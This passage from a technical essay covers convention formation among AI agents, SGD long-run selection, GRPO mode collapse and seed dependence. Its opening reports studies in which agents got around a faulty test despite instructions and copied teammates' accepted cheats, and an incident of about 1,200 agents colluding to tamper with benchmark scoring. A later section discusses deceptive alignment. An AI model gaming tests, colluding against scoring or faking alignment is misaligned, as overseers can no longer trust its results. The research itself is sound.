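
The conventions in the naming game are harmless, but practices that break the rules can also spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests, so an honest agent could either fail the faulty test or report it. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

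Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. When the record contained a single accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%. The rise was smaller for gpt-5.6-terra, where 58% cheated, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

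Cheating is not a convention in the sense used so far, because an agent can pass the faulty test whether or not its teammates cheat. Vaid suggests instead that the record gives agents permission to cheat, a method that works, or both. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval matters. But many agents copied even without approval. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

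This is closer to imitating successful players than to best response. As in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, a practice can spread quickly after a few visible successes.

Vaid also set up networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. No submission carried an acceptance label. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

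Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when an earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

The agents carried the habit of cheating to new problems, but mainly through their context. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents whose first record contained an accepted cheat and 32% among those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

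Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents have also organized cheating themselves. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

### Would the same convention win in the long run?

None of these experiments ran long enough to test stochastic stability, which would require observing a population leave its conventions many times. Vaid's networks lasted five rounds. Flint and colleagues stopped each group-size simulation when the group agreed or after 1,000 population rounds. Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000, but recorded when a group first agreed rather than how long the agreement lasted. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups at full agreement and left them alone, the only convention to collapse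 was Q, among Llama 3.1 agents.

Longer runs might not help much at ordinary settings. Once every memory contains only one word, the chance of choosing the other is so small that Flint and colleagues treat agreement as permanent. The formula exp(w/T) never gives a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a group would eventually switch, but this could take an extremely long time.

With the recorded probabilities, a proper test would require fairly little computation. Researchers could simulate about ten players at a temperature high enough for frequent switching, measure the time spent at each convention, and repeat the simulation at lower temperatures. To test risk dominance, they would also need words with different payoffs, which Flint Ashery and colleagues leave to future work.

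For now, the best evidence on which convention would last comes from experiments with committed minorities. Passaro and colleagues found that, in populations where any two players could meet, the word that usually won from a fresh start was also harder to overturn in 34 of 44 cases. The two words were equally hard to overturn in four cases, and the usual winner was easier to overturn in the other six. Committed players are not the same as rare mistakes, but the convention that usually forms first would probably also persist in most cases.

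The agents in these naming-game populations were also copies of one model, so they shared the same leanings. The subagents in a composite agent might have different leanings, and training would keep changing the weights that produce those leanings.

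## Theory: where noisy gradient training settles

The agents in the naming game kept the same weights throughout. Training changes a network's weights with some randomness, so we can ask where the weights would be most of the time if training continued for long enough.

A network's parameters are its weights and any other numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a function of the parameters that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a short way in the direction in which it falls fastest. Finding this direction exactly would require the gradient, or slope, of the loss over all the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Each step is

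new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient + noise),

where η is the step size, or learning rate, and the noise is the error in the estimate.

A minimum is a point where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby. Without noise, the parameters normally settle at one minimum and stay there. With noise and a constant step size, they keep moving around it, and eventually a run of errors in the same direction can carry them over a ridge to another minimum.

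### How training resembles a game, and how it differs

| Learning in a game | Training a network |
| --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | Minimum of the loss |
| Basin of attraction | Starting points from which descent without noise leads to a given minimum |
| Mutation | Noise that pushes the parameters uphill |
| Mutation rate | Step size, together with the strength of the noise |
| Resistance | Cost of climbing out of a basin |

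A smaller step size makes escapes rarer because the parameters need more steps to climb the same ridge, and errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

A network trained by SGD differs from a population of players because SGD adjusts every parameter to lower the same loss, whereas each player responds to their own payoff. Suppose training sets the probabilities p and q with which two subagents play Up in Game B. If training adjusts p to raise the first subagent's payoff and q to raise the second's, p and q both fall whenever both are below 2/3, so Down/Down is stable.

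Suppose that training lowers a single loss, −(2 + 3pq), which is minus the subagents' average payoff. Any small positive p and q then grow until both subagents play Up, with no ridge to cross. Down/Down is still an equilibrium of the game, but it is not a minimum of the loss. So if changing several subagents at once lowers the loss, training may not preserve an arrangement in which no subagent would switch unilaterally.

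### Which minimum wins in the long run

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, adapt the method of Freidlin and Wentzell, which the 1993 papers also used, to SGD with a small constant step size. They give every path of the parameters a cost that measures how unlikely the noise is to produce it. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the cost is the total over time of

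(velocity + gradient)² / (2σ²).

Descent without noise has a velocity equal to minus the gradient, so it costs nothing. For a climb, we can rewrite the square as (velocity − gradient)² + 4 × velocity × gradient. The first term is never negative, and the second adds up to four times the rise in the loss. The cheapest climb therefore retraces the descent in reverse, which makes the first term zero, and its cost is

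2 × height of the ridge / σ².

The probability of the climb is roughly exp(−cost/η). If we write ε for exp(−1/η), this is ε raised to the cost, so the cost plays the same role as the number of mutations in a game. As in a game, we find the lowest-cost tree rooted at each minimum. The total cost of that tree is the minimum's energy, E. In the long run, the share of time SGD spends near each minimum is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), so as the step size η shrinks, SGD spends nearly all its time near the minimum with the lowest energy.

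Azizian and colleagues also prove that SGD spends very little time at maxima and saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. *Asymptotic Stability and Equilibrium Selection in Quasi-Feller Systems with Minimal Moment Conditions* (2026) rules out strict maxima and saddle points under weaker assumptions about the noise, but that result does not rank the minima.

If the noise has the same variance everywhere, a minimum's energy is 2/σ² times its loss, plus a constant, so the deepest minimum has the lowest energy and persists in the long run. Minus the loss then acts as a potential function, and the long-run shares follow the logit choice formula with β = 2/(ησ²).

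However, the noise usually varies, and this can change where training settles. For example, a loss with one parameter can have two minima separated by a ridge.

| | Shallow minimum | Deep minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height of the ridge above it | 1 | 2 |
| Noise variance in its basin | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of leaving | 2 | 1 |
| Approximate wait at step size 0.1 | 485 million steps | 22,000 steps |
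| Approximate wait at step size 0.05 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ steps | 485 million steps |

At a step size of 0.1, the long-run odds favour the shallow minimum by about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1. If the variance were 1 in both basins, the odds would favour the deep minimum by about e²⁰. Both figures leave out constant factors, which can matter when the step size is not tiny. As Bergin and Lipman found for mistakes in games, we need to know how the noise varies, not just that it is small, to predict which outcome is favoured in the long run.

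*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) applies the same result to generative models and also concludes that training with a small step size concentrates on the minima of a certain quantity, which may differ from the minima of the loss.

The method also works when no single function falls at every step, as when training adjusts each subagent for its own payoff. *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (2026) explains that the minimum action over paths then replaces the difference in height. We still use the trees to calculate long-run shares from these minimum actions, but we can no longer get the actions directly from a loss.

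### The time to reach the best minimum

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, prove that the expected number of steps to reach the global minimum, the one with the lowest loss, is roughly exp(E/η). E now measures how hard that minimum is to reach from a given starting point, and traps off the direct route can make it larger.

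Suppose SGD starts at a minimum that lies between the global minimum and a trap. The barrier out of this starting minimum is 3 toward the global minimum and 2 toward the trap, and the barrier out of the trap is 4. SGD then falls into the trap about e^(1/η) times before it first crosses to the global minimum, and each stay in the trap lasts about e^(4/η) steps. Reaching the global minimum therefore takes about e^(5/η) steps, compared with e^(3/η) without the trap.

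Azizian and colleagues tested this on a two-parameter function with the same layout, using 500 runs at each step size. The average time grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate.

If every minimum is global, E is zero and the wait grows more slowly than exponentially. Researchers have proved that some neural networks have this property under certain conditions. But SGD can leave the global minimum after reaching it. In the two-minimum example, SGD at a step size of 0.1 leaves the deep minimum after about 22,000 steps.

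### When training ends first

In a training run of a million steps, SGD will typically cross only ridges with barriers below about 13.8η, because e^13.8 is about a million. In the two-minimum example with a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at the deep minimum will probably end at the shallow one, as the long-run theory predicts. With a step size of 0.05, it will probably stay at the deep minimum throughout.

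*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for losses with one parameter. If the noise has finite variance and SGD starts not too close to the edge of a basin, it settles at that basin's minimum when the number of steps is much larger than 1/η but much smaller than 1/η², where η is the step size. For a step size of 0.001, this is well over a thousand steps but well under a million.

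Developers also usually shrink the step size during training. SGD then converges instead of moving between minima forever, and where it ends up depends on where it started. Azizian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no result that gives the long-run distribution in this case.

A rough calculation shows how slowly the step size η would have to shrink for selection to survive. The chance of leaving a minimum in step n is about exp(−R/η), where R is the minimum's resistance to escape. If η is c/ln n, this chance is n^(−R/c), so escapes eventually stop if R is greater than c, as in slowly growing populations. The two-minimum example therefore has three possible outcomes.

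| Step size after n steps | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| c/ln n, with c above 2 | SGD keeps switching, but the chance of finding it at the shallow minimum approaches one |
| c/ln n, with c between 1 and 2 | It settles at the shallow minimum for good |
| c/ln n, with c below 1, or any faster decrease | It settles for good at either minimum |

With c = 2, the step size would still be 0.14 after a million steps and about 0.10 after a billion. A schedule that brings the step size close to zero within one run shrinks it far too quickly for long-run selection to apply.

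### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it, and sharp if it rises quickly. Many researchers think that networks at flat minima do better on new data and that SGD tends to find such minima. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews evidence that gradient noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, which would make sharp minima easier to leave.

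The long-run theory supports this under some conditions. Azizian and colleagues consider noise whose variance is proportional to both the loss and its curvature, a pattern suggested by earlier experiments. The effective barrier to leaving a minimum is then inversely proportional to the curvature, but depends only on the logarithm of the loss. Halving the curvature therefore doubles the barrier. If the loss is 1 at the ridge and 0.1 at the minimum, for example, doubling the barrier by deepening the minimum would require lowering its loss to 0.01.

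But noise does not always favour flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, study networks with a continuous range of equally good minima. With a small step size, SGD acts approximately as if it were minimizing

loss + (η/4) × average squared size of the batch gradient.

Among minima with equal loss, noisy gradient training moves towards the one where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. Whether this is also the flattest minimum depends on the noise in the labels, the answers given in the training data.

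We can see why in a very small network that multiplies its input by k, then multiplies the result by a to get one output and by b to get another. The correct outputs are 4 and 0.1 times the input, plus noise. Any nonzero k works equally well, provided a is 4/k and b is 0.1/k. The flattest solution has a k² of about 2.8. If the two labels are equally noisy, the gradient also fluctuates least there. If nearly all the noise is in the second label, the gradient fluctuates least when k² is about 0.1, where the total curvature is about 14 times as high.

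Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. The more unevenly they spread the noise over the labels, the sharper the solutions became. The sharpening stopped when they switched from batches to the full dataset partway through training, so the batch noise was causing it. SGD could therefore reach different solutions on two datasets that differ only in their label errors.

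### Exploration followed by freezing

These preferences matter only while training can still move between minima. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured when this movement stops in a network that recognizes handwritten digits (*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2026). They saved the network at many points during an SGD run and continued training from each point on the full dataset. This removes the batch noise, so each branch descended into the valley SGD occupied at that moment. To tell whether two branches had reached the same valley, they compared which test images each got wrong.

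Branches from early in the run led to different valleys, and later ones tended to lead to flatter valleys. Branches that started after a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all led to similar solutions. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

They then repeated the experiment with step sizes from 0.002 to 0.1 and batches of 10 to 500 images, running each combination 20 times. Larger steps and smaller batches both strengthen the noise. Stronger noise delayed freezing, with time measured as the number of steps times the step size, and led to flatter final solutions.

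A model with two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other, explains this result. As training proceeds, the ridge between the valleys rises and both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise. Early on, the parameters cross the ridge often, and the chance of finding them in the flatter valley stays close to the value it would settle at if the valleys and ridge stopped changing. Later the parameters stop crossing, so this chance stays fixed.

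In the model, stronger noise makes the parameters more likely to end up in the flatter valley. It weakens the preference for that valley at any given stage, but it also keeps the parameters moving until a later stage, when the preference is stronger, and the second effect is larger. If one valley is twice as flat as the other, the model's approximate formula implies that quadrupling the noise doubles the odds of ending up in the flatter one.

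The final valley depends on when the crossings stop, so this form of selection is not the kind that stochastic stability describes. Freezing also happened here with a constant step size, so keeping the step size constant would not be enough to make the long-run theory apply.

### Occasional large jumps

The results above assume that large gradient errors are extremely rare. If the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that such errors are unusual but not extremely rare, one large jump can carry the parameters out of a basin without a long climb.

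Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, study noise in which the chance of an error larger than u falls roughly like u^(−α). Developers often limit the length of each step, which they call clipping. Leaving a wide basin may then take several large jumps. If it takes J jumps, the expected wait is roughly

(1/η)^(J(α − 1) + 1).

With α = 1.5 and a step size of 0.01, leaving a minimum takes about 1,000 steps if one jump is enough, 10,000 if it takes two and 100,000 if it takes three. With Gaussian noise and an escape cost of 2, it would take about 10⁸⁷ steps. As the step size shrinks, SGD with clipping spends almost all its time at the minima that take the most jumps to leave.

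The number of jumps depends on the basin's width, not its depth, as with equal mistake rates in a game. Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere is closer to logit choice.

Wang and Rhee argue that the theory for light-tailed noise predicts escapes far too slow to explain how SGD finds flat minima. I don't think this settles the matter, because Yang and colleagues' model produces fast crossings without heavy tails while the ridges are still low. It is also unclear how heavy-tailed ordinary gradient noise is. Huang and Deng report that researchers still disagree about what causes large gradient errors, and that in language models they may come from the uneven frequency of words. In their experiments, Wang and Rhee found flatter solutions by adding heavy-tailed noise and then clipping it.

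### Do the theorems apply to large networks?

Azizian and colleagues' theorems cover plain SGD with a small constant step size. Developers of large language models usually use Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each parameter's steps according to its past gradients, and they change the step size during training.

The theorems also require some noise in every direction. With N training examples, the noise from random batches can push the parameters in at most N − 1 independent directions, so a network with more parameters than examples does not meet this condition. If the network fits every example perfectly, the noise can disappear, and SGD then cannot leave that solution.

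There may also be no separate minima to choose between. Huang and Deng describe evidence that paths of nearly constant low loss connect the minima that different runs reach. Some of the apparent differences between these minima come only from the order of the network's internal units, which does not affect its output. Yang and colleagues found ridges on the paths they tested between solutions, but other paths might go around them.

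If all the minima form one connected set, the theorems predict that SGD will spend nearly all its time close to this set, but not where on it. Networks at different points on the set can respond differently to new inputs, so we could infer little about a network's behaviour from this prediction. Slow drift along the set, as in Xu and colleagues' model, would then matter more than escapes over ridges.

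Even where the assumptions hold, researchers would still have to calculate the energies, which depend on the shape of the loss and on the noise along every likely route. Azizian and colleagues describe this as an open challenge. For a composite agent, I expect the branching experiment to be more useful. Researchers could continue training from several saved points with very large batches, which would remove most of the noise, and compare how the subagents end up dividing the work. If every branch after some point led to the same division, training had probably settled on it by then.

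## Experiments: do repeated training runs reach the same behaviour?

Branches of one training run can agree simply because they share its early history, so their agreement doesn't show that separate runs would reach the same behaviour. A separate run might settle just as firmly on a different division of work between subagents.

Suppose a trained language model, asked for a random digit, nearly always answers 7. This concentration on one of several equally good answers is called mode collapse. The outcome is predictable if every training run collapses to 7, but depends on the run if some collapse to 7 and others to 3. Researchers usually test this by changing the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data.

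### How chance picks a correct answer

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, and a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward therefore does not favour one correct solution over another.

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows.

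1. The model answers the same problem several times.
2. The program scores each answer.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B with probability 40% each, and a wrong answer with probability 20%. In a group of eight answers, A happens to appear four times, B twice and the wrong answer twice. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong answer about −1.73.

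If the model chooses answers with probability proportional to exp(score), the update changes each answer's score by the product of the step size, the answer's advantage and the number of times it appeared. With a step size of 0.1, the scores of A and B rise by 0.23 and 0.12, and the wrong answer's score falls by 0.35. The new probabilities are 46%, 41% and 13%. A now has a better chance of appearing most often in the next group, and so of increasing its lead.

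A correct answer can also become too rare to recover. At a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight answers, and training cannot reinforce an answer that does not appear.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested this in a simulation with 20 possible answers, three of them correct. They ran GRPO with five seeds for each set of starting odds.

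| Starting odds of the three correct answers | Winner in the five runs |
| --- | --- |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The first answer every time |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The first answer every time |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first three times, the others once each |

Each of the fifteen runs concentrated on a single correct answer. The winner was predictable from the start when the starting odds were unequal, but when they were equal, it was whichever answer the early samples favoured. Five runs with equal odds are too few to show that the three answers had equal chances, but they show that identical rewards and starting odds can lead to different winners.

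In a symmetric coordination game with rare mistakes, play spends half its time in each convention over the long run. In these experiments, each training run settles on one convention and stays there, so the split appears across runs rather than over time.

Researchers disagree about why GRPO collapses. According to Lochab and colleagues, the average update favours the leading answer. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that the average update leaves the ratio between correct answers unchanged, so only sampling noise changes it. This is the same process as genetic drift in biology, where chance alone eliminates a gene variant. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO in the same way and finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them.

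Both accounts are correct under their own assumptions. An ordinary gradient step, as in the example, raises the score of the more common correct answer by a larger amount. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume an update that corrects for how common each answer is, so all correct answers grow by the same percentage on average. An answer's chance of winning would then equal its starting share among the correct answers. The favourite would win all five runs only about 6% of the time at starting odds of 4 : 2 : 1, and about 1% of the time at 1.5 : 1.2 : 1.

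The simulation therefore fits the self-reinforcing account much better, as expected, because it used ordinary steps on separate scores. In a language model, different answers share parameters, so either account could fit better.

The outcome also depends on the training method. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, leads to one solution dominating. They find that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pushes the preferred answers towards equal probability.

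### Neglected answers rarely return

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model with 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses represented two equally good ways of solving a problem. With unlimited samples the two sets would have stayed equally likely, but with groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples their probabilities drifted apart, generally faster with smaller groups.

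They then ran 900 simulations, including some in which one set started with fewer responses. In 832 of them, one way of solving the problem became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group would contain, on average, fewer than one example of it. Only 2.6% of these recovered over the next 200 updates. Longer runs might have shown more recoveries, but the typical neglected set was still losing probability.

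These simulations penalized the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The optimum of this penalized objective keeps the original ratio between equally rewarded responses, so the objective alone gives no reason to expect the collapse.

Changing the training update can prevent collapse onto one answer. Lochab and colleagues gave rarer correct answers more weight, which kept the three answers in their simulation close to equal. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 81.9% to 84.5%, but lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 47.1% to 45.0%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly corrects for how often each outcome appears, so that only reward determines which outcomes are favoured.

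### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Self-consistency training needs no answer key. The model answers a problem several times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. This is in effect a coordination game among the attempts, because any answer earns the reward if enough attempts produce it.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) describes a model in which the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt matches it, while exploration of strength c pulls the n possible answers towards equal probability. Under one form of gradient training, this model is the standard equation for selection with mutation in a pure coordination game.

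Let M be the probability of the leading answer and m the probability of each of the others. The reward raises the leader's score at a rate of M(1 − M)(M − m), and exploration lowers it at a rate of c(M − 1/n). Since M − 1/n equals (M − m)(n − 1)/n, these balance when either all answers are equally likely or

c = (n / (n − 1)) × M(1 − M).

The right-hand side is largest when M is one half, and this maximum is the most exploration under which a collapsed outcome can persist. With ten possible answers, there are three ranges.

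| Exploration c | Stable outcomes | What determines the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.10 | Ten, each with a different leading answer | Which answer leads at the start |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | The same ten, plus an even spread | How far ahead the leader starts |
| Above 0.28 | An even spread only | The starting point does not matter |

At c = 0.2, for example, a leader that starts above about 24% grows to 76%, provided the other answers start equal. If it starts below that, it falls back to 10%.

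In Game A, enough noise removes the worse convention and leaves the better one. Here all the answers are symmetric, so enough exploration removes every convention at once. Exploration that applies equally to all answers also preserves their ranking from most to least common, so it cannot replace a wrong majority answer with the right one.

Hwang and Hwang then trained a small mathematics model on 128 problems, with eight attempts per group. They measured collapse among problems whose leading answer initially held less than 90% of the probability. Across six seeds without exploration, 66% to 79% of these problems had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. A bonus for rare answers should prevent this if its strength is above about 0.51. At a strength of 0.6, at most 2% collapsed in any of the six runs.

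Where the bonus enters the calculation also matters. When the researchers added the same bonus after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, at least 62% of the problems collapsed. Preventing collapse with the bonus raised the chance that 32 attempts included a correct answer from 56% to 71%, but lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 48% to 37%.

### When every problem gets the same answer

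A model trained on many problems can collapse further and give the same answer to all of them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that, under standard training conditions, majority-vote rewards create a stable collapsed state shared across problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this collapse tends to happen with larger training sets.

Training strengthens each problem's initial majority answer, but some parameters affect all the problems and can push them towards a common answer. With N problems, the parameters specific to one problem receive 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameters receive all of it. With more problems, a small shared preference therefore has longer to grow before training fixes a separate answer for each problem.

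In one of Ding's simulations, the threshold was about 536 problems. Well below it, each problem kept its own answer, and well above it, they all ended with the same one. With 584 problems and identical settings, some seeds collapsed to a single answer and others did not. Sampling noise determined which seeds would collapse, and it did so within about the first 100 passes through the data.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare two sums without giving it the correct answers. In one setup, 17 of 42 runs across seven training-set sizes collapsed. Removing the direction in which all answers could shift together prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Subagents that share many parameters might have the same problem, since an update for one could push the others towards the same arrangement.

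### How long whole networks remember their start

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image-recognition networks that were identical except for a small change to one network's weights. Both networks in a pair saw the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make them diverge.

To measure the divergence, the researchers checked whether the loss rose along a straight line between the two trained networks' weights. The networks performed about equally well overall, but the loss between them was clearly higher, and they represented images differently. Reordering the internal units did not remove the rise in loss, which suggests that the networks differed in more than the order of their units.

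The same small changes had much less effect after just 0.5% of training. Halfway through, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a ridge. This resembles the freezing that Yang and colleagues observed.

Starting from a pre-trained network usually makes training much more stable. However, longer pre-training made some language models more sensitive during fine-tuning, so pre-training does not guarantee that repeated runs will reach the same behaviour.

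Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied a different lasting effect of initialization. They varied the size of an image network's initial weights and measured how much its final accuracy changed.

| Training method, batches of 128 images | Difference in test accuracy between initial scales |
| --- | --- |
| SGD with a low step size | 26.5 percentage points |
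| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| SGD with standard tuned settings | 0.0 points |

With low-step SGD, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every initial scale, yet test accuracy ranged from 85% to below 59%. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this.

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes is a poor measure of forgetting. The relevant measure depends on what erases the initial scale:

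- for batch noise, the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size;
- for a penalty on large weights, the sum of the step sizes times the strength of the penalty;
- for methods such as Adam, the sum of the step sizes.

Over 10,000 steps of size 0.001, a weight penalty of strength 0.01 by itself shrinks the contribution of the initial weights by about 10%. Over the same number of steps of size 0.01, it shrinks that contribution by about 63%.

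Das and colleagues' results show that training can erase the effect of the initial weights' scale, but the trained network may still depend on the seed. The researchers averaged accuracy over ten seeds at each scale, which can hide differences between runs. Kwok and colleagues' results show that even equally accurate networks can differ, for example in the mistakes they make.

### Which behaviours change with the seed

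In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. They tested whether its decisions depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off halfway or replacing it with neutral filler. If the content matters, keeping the first half should change fewer decisions than using filler.

In three runs with the same reward for accuracy and only the seed changed, the difference was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, so one run could have led to the opposite conclusion from another.

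Repeated training runs often shift a behaviour in the same direction but by different amounts. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to use a certain style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points in three runs. Only the largest increase was clearly above zero on its own.

Some behaviours of a model can also vary more between training runs than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed affected accuracy more than any tested change in training data or method. But in all three runs the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and its reasoning stayed about the same length.

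*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured agreement with a political party in three models, with three seeds each. The typical spread across seeds was small, between 0.012 and 0.076 on the paper's agreement score. The study suggests that GRPO adds variation because each run trains on answers the model itself sampled. DPO generally reduced variation.

Some outcomes are quite consistent across training runs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on text that strengthened or weakened a grammatical preference. Every predicted direction held in all five seeds, and the largest effect ranged only from 0.66 to 0.84.

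In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random numbers using 100 different wordings. Before fine-tuning, the distribution of answers depended heavily on the wording. Fine-tuning on example responses made the distributions nearly identical across wordings, and they closely matched one that the original model already produced for a particular wording. Later training further concentrated the answers on the numbers that this distribution favoured.

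The researchers even used the untrained version of one model family to find a distribution that predicted the fine-tuned behaviour of another. They compared two model families rather than repeated runs, so they did not directly test the effect of the seed. But their results fit the simulations with unequal starting odds, where an existing preference made the winner predictable.

### Teams that work only with their own partners

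In self-play, agents learn by practising with copies of themselves or with the same partners throughout training. Each team can learn a convention that works among its own members but fails with agents from another run.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrated this in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They receive a reward of 1 if they match on any of nine levers, 0.9 if they match on the tenth, and nothing if they don't match. Self-play teams learn to use one of the nine. If each team picks its lever independently and at random, players from different teams match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11.

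Other-Play trains each player with partners for whom the nine interchangeable levers have been randomly relabelled. Players therefore cannot establish a convention of choosing any one of those nine, but they can still recognize the tenth. They learn to choose it and receive a reward of 0.9 with partners from any run. This makes the outcome predictable, although the reward is slightly lower than for coordinating on one of the other nine levers.

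The researchers found the same problem in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their own partners but less than 3 with partners from other runs. Other-Play raised the score with partners from other runs to about 15, and to about 22 when the agents also learned to predict their own cards.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in 2021 that Other-Play can still leave several incompatible solutions, because it does not always break ties between equally good solutions in the same way. In 2025, Muglich and colleagues extended the approach to changes of strategy that preserve a team's expected reward, even if they are not symmetries of the game. Training agents to be compatible under these changes further improved coordination between agents from different runs.

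The same test could work for a composite agent. Researchers could train it several times, then replace one subagent with its counterpart from another run. A sharp fall in performance would suggest that the runs had learned incompatible arrangements, even if each performed well on its own.

### High or low path dependence?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, compares two views of training. If training is highly path-dependent, similar runs can produce very different models, so predicting the result requires knowing the order in which a model acquires its abilities. If path dependence is low, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution, and the data and the training method's general biases are enough to predict it.

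This matters most when models behave alike during training but differ later. Hubinger worries about a model that performs well only to get through training, which might be hard to distinguish from one that has the intended goal.

Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence was that fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT generalized very differently after training on the same data, and that reinforcement learning runs succeeded or failed by chance. His evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a network fails on new arithmetic problems for a long time and then learns the exact rule. He also cited evidence that gradient training finds particular solutions about as often as random sampling does among networks that fit the data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible.

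The later results don't support either view of training as a whole. Runs tend to reach the same behaviour when they start with the same strong bias, or when training removes their initial differences. They tend to differ when several outcomes are equally good, or when the settings are close to a threshold. Grokking is weaker evidence for low path dependence than it may seem, because an exact arithmetic rule determines every answer, which leaves little room for behaviour to differ.

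As in the naming game, runs may agree only because they all started in the same basin of attraction. To test this, researchers could start runs from different established behaviours and see whether they still reach the same one.

Many seed comparisons use only three runs, which is too few to rule out path dependence. If each run were equally likely to reach either of two behaviours, three runs would all reach the same one 25% of the time, five runs about 6% and ten runs 0.2%. A behaviour that appears in one run out of ten would be absent from all three runs 73% of the time.

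## Whether a settled composite agent acts like one utility maximizer

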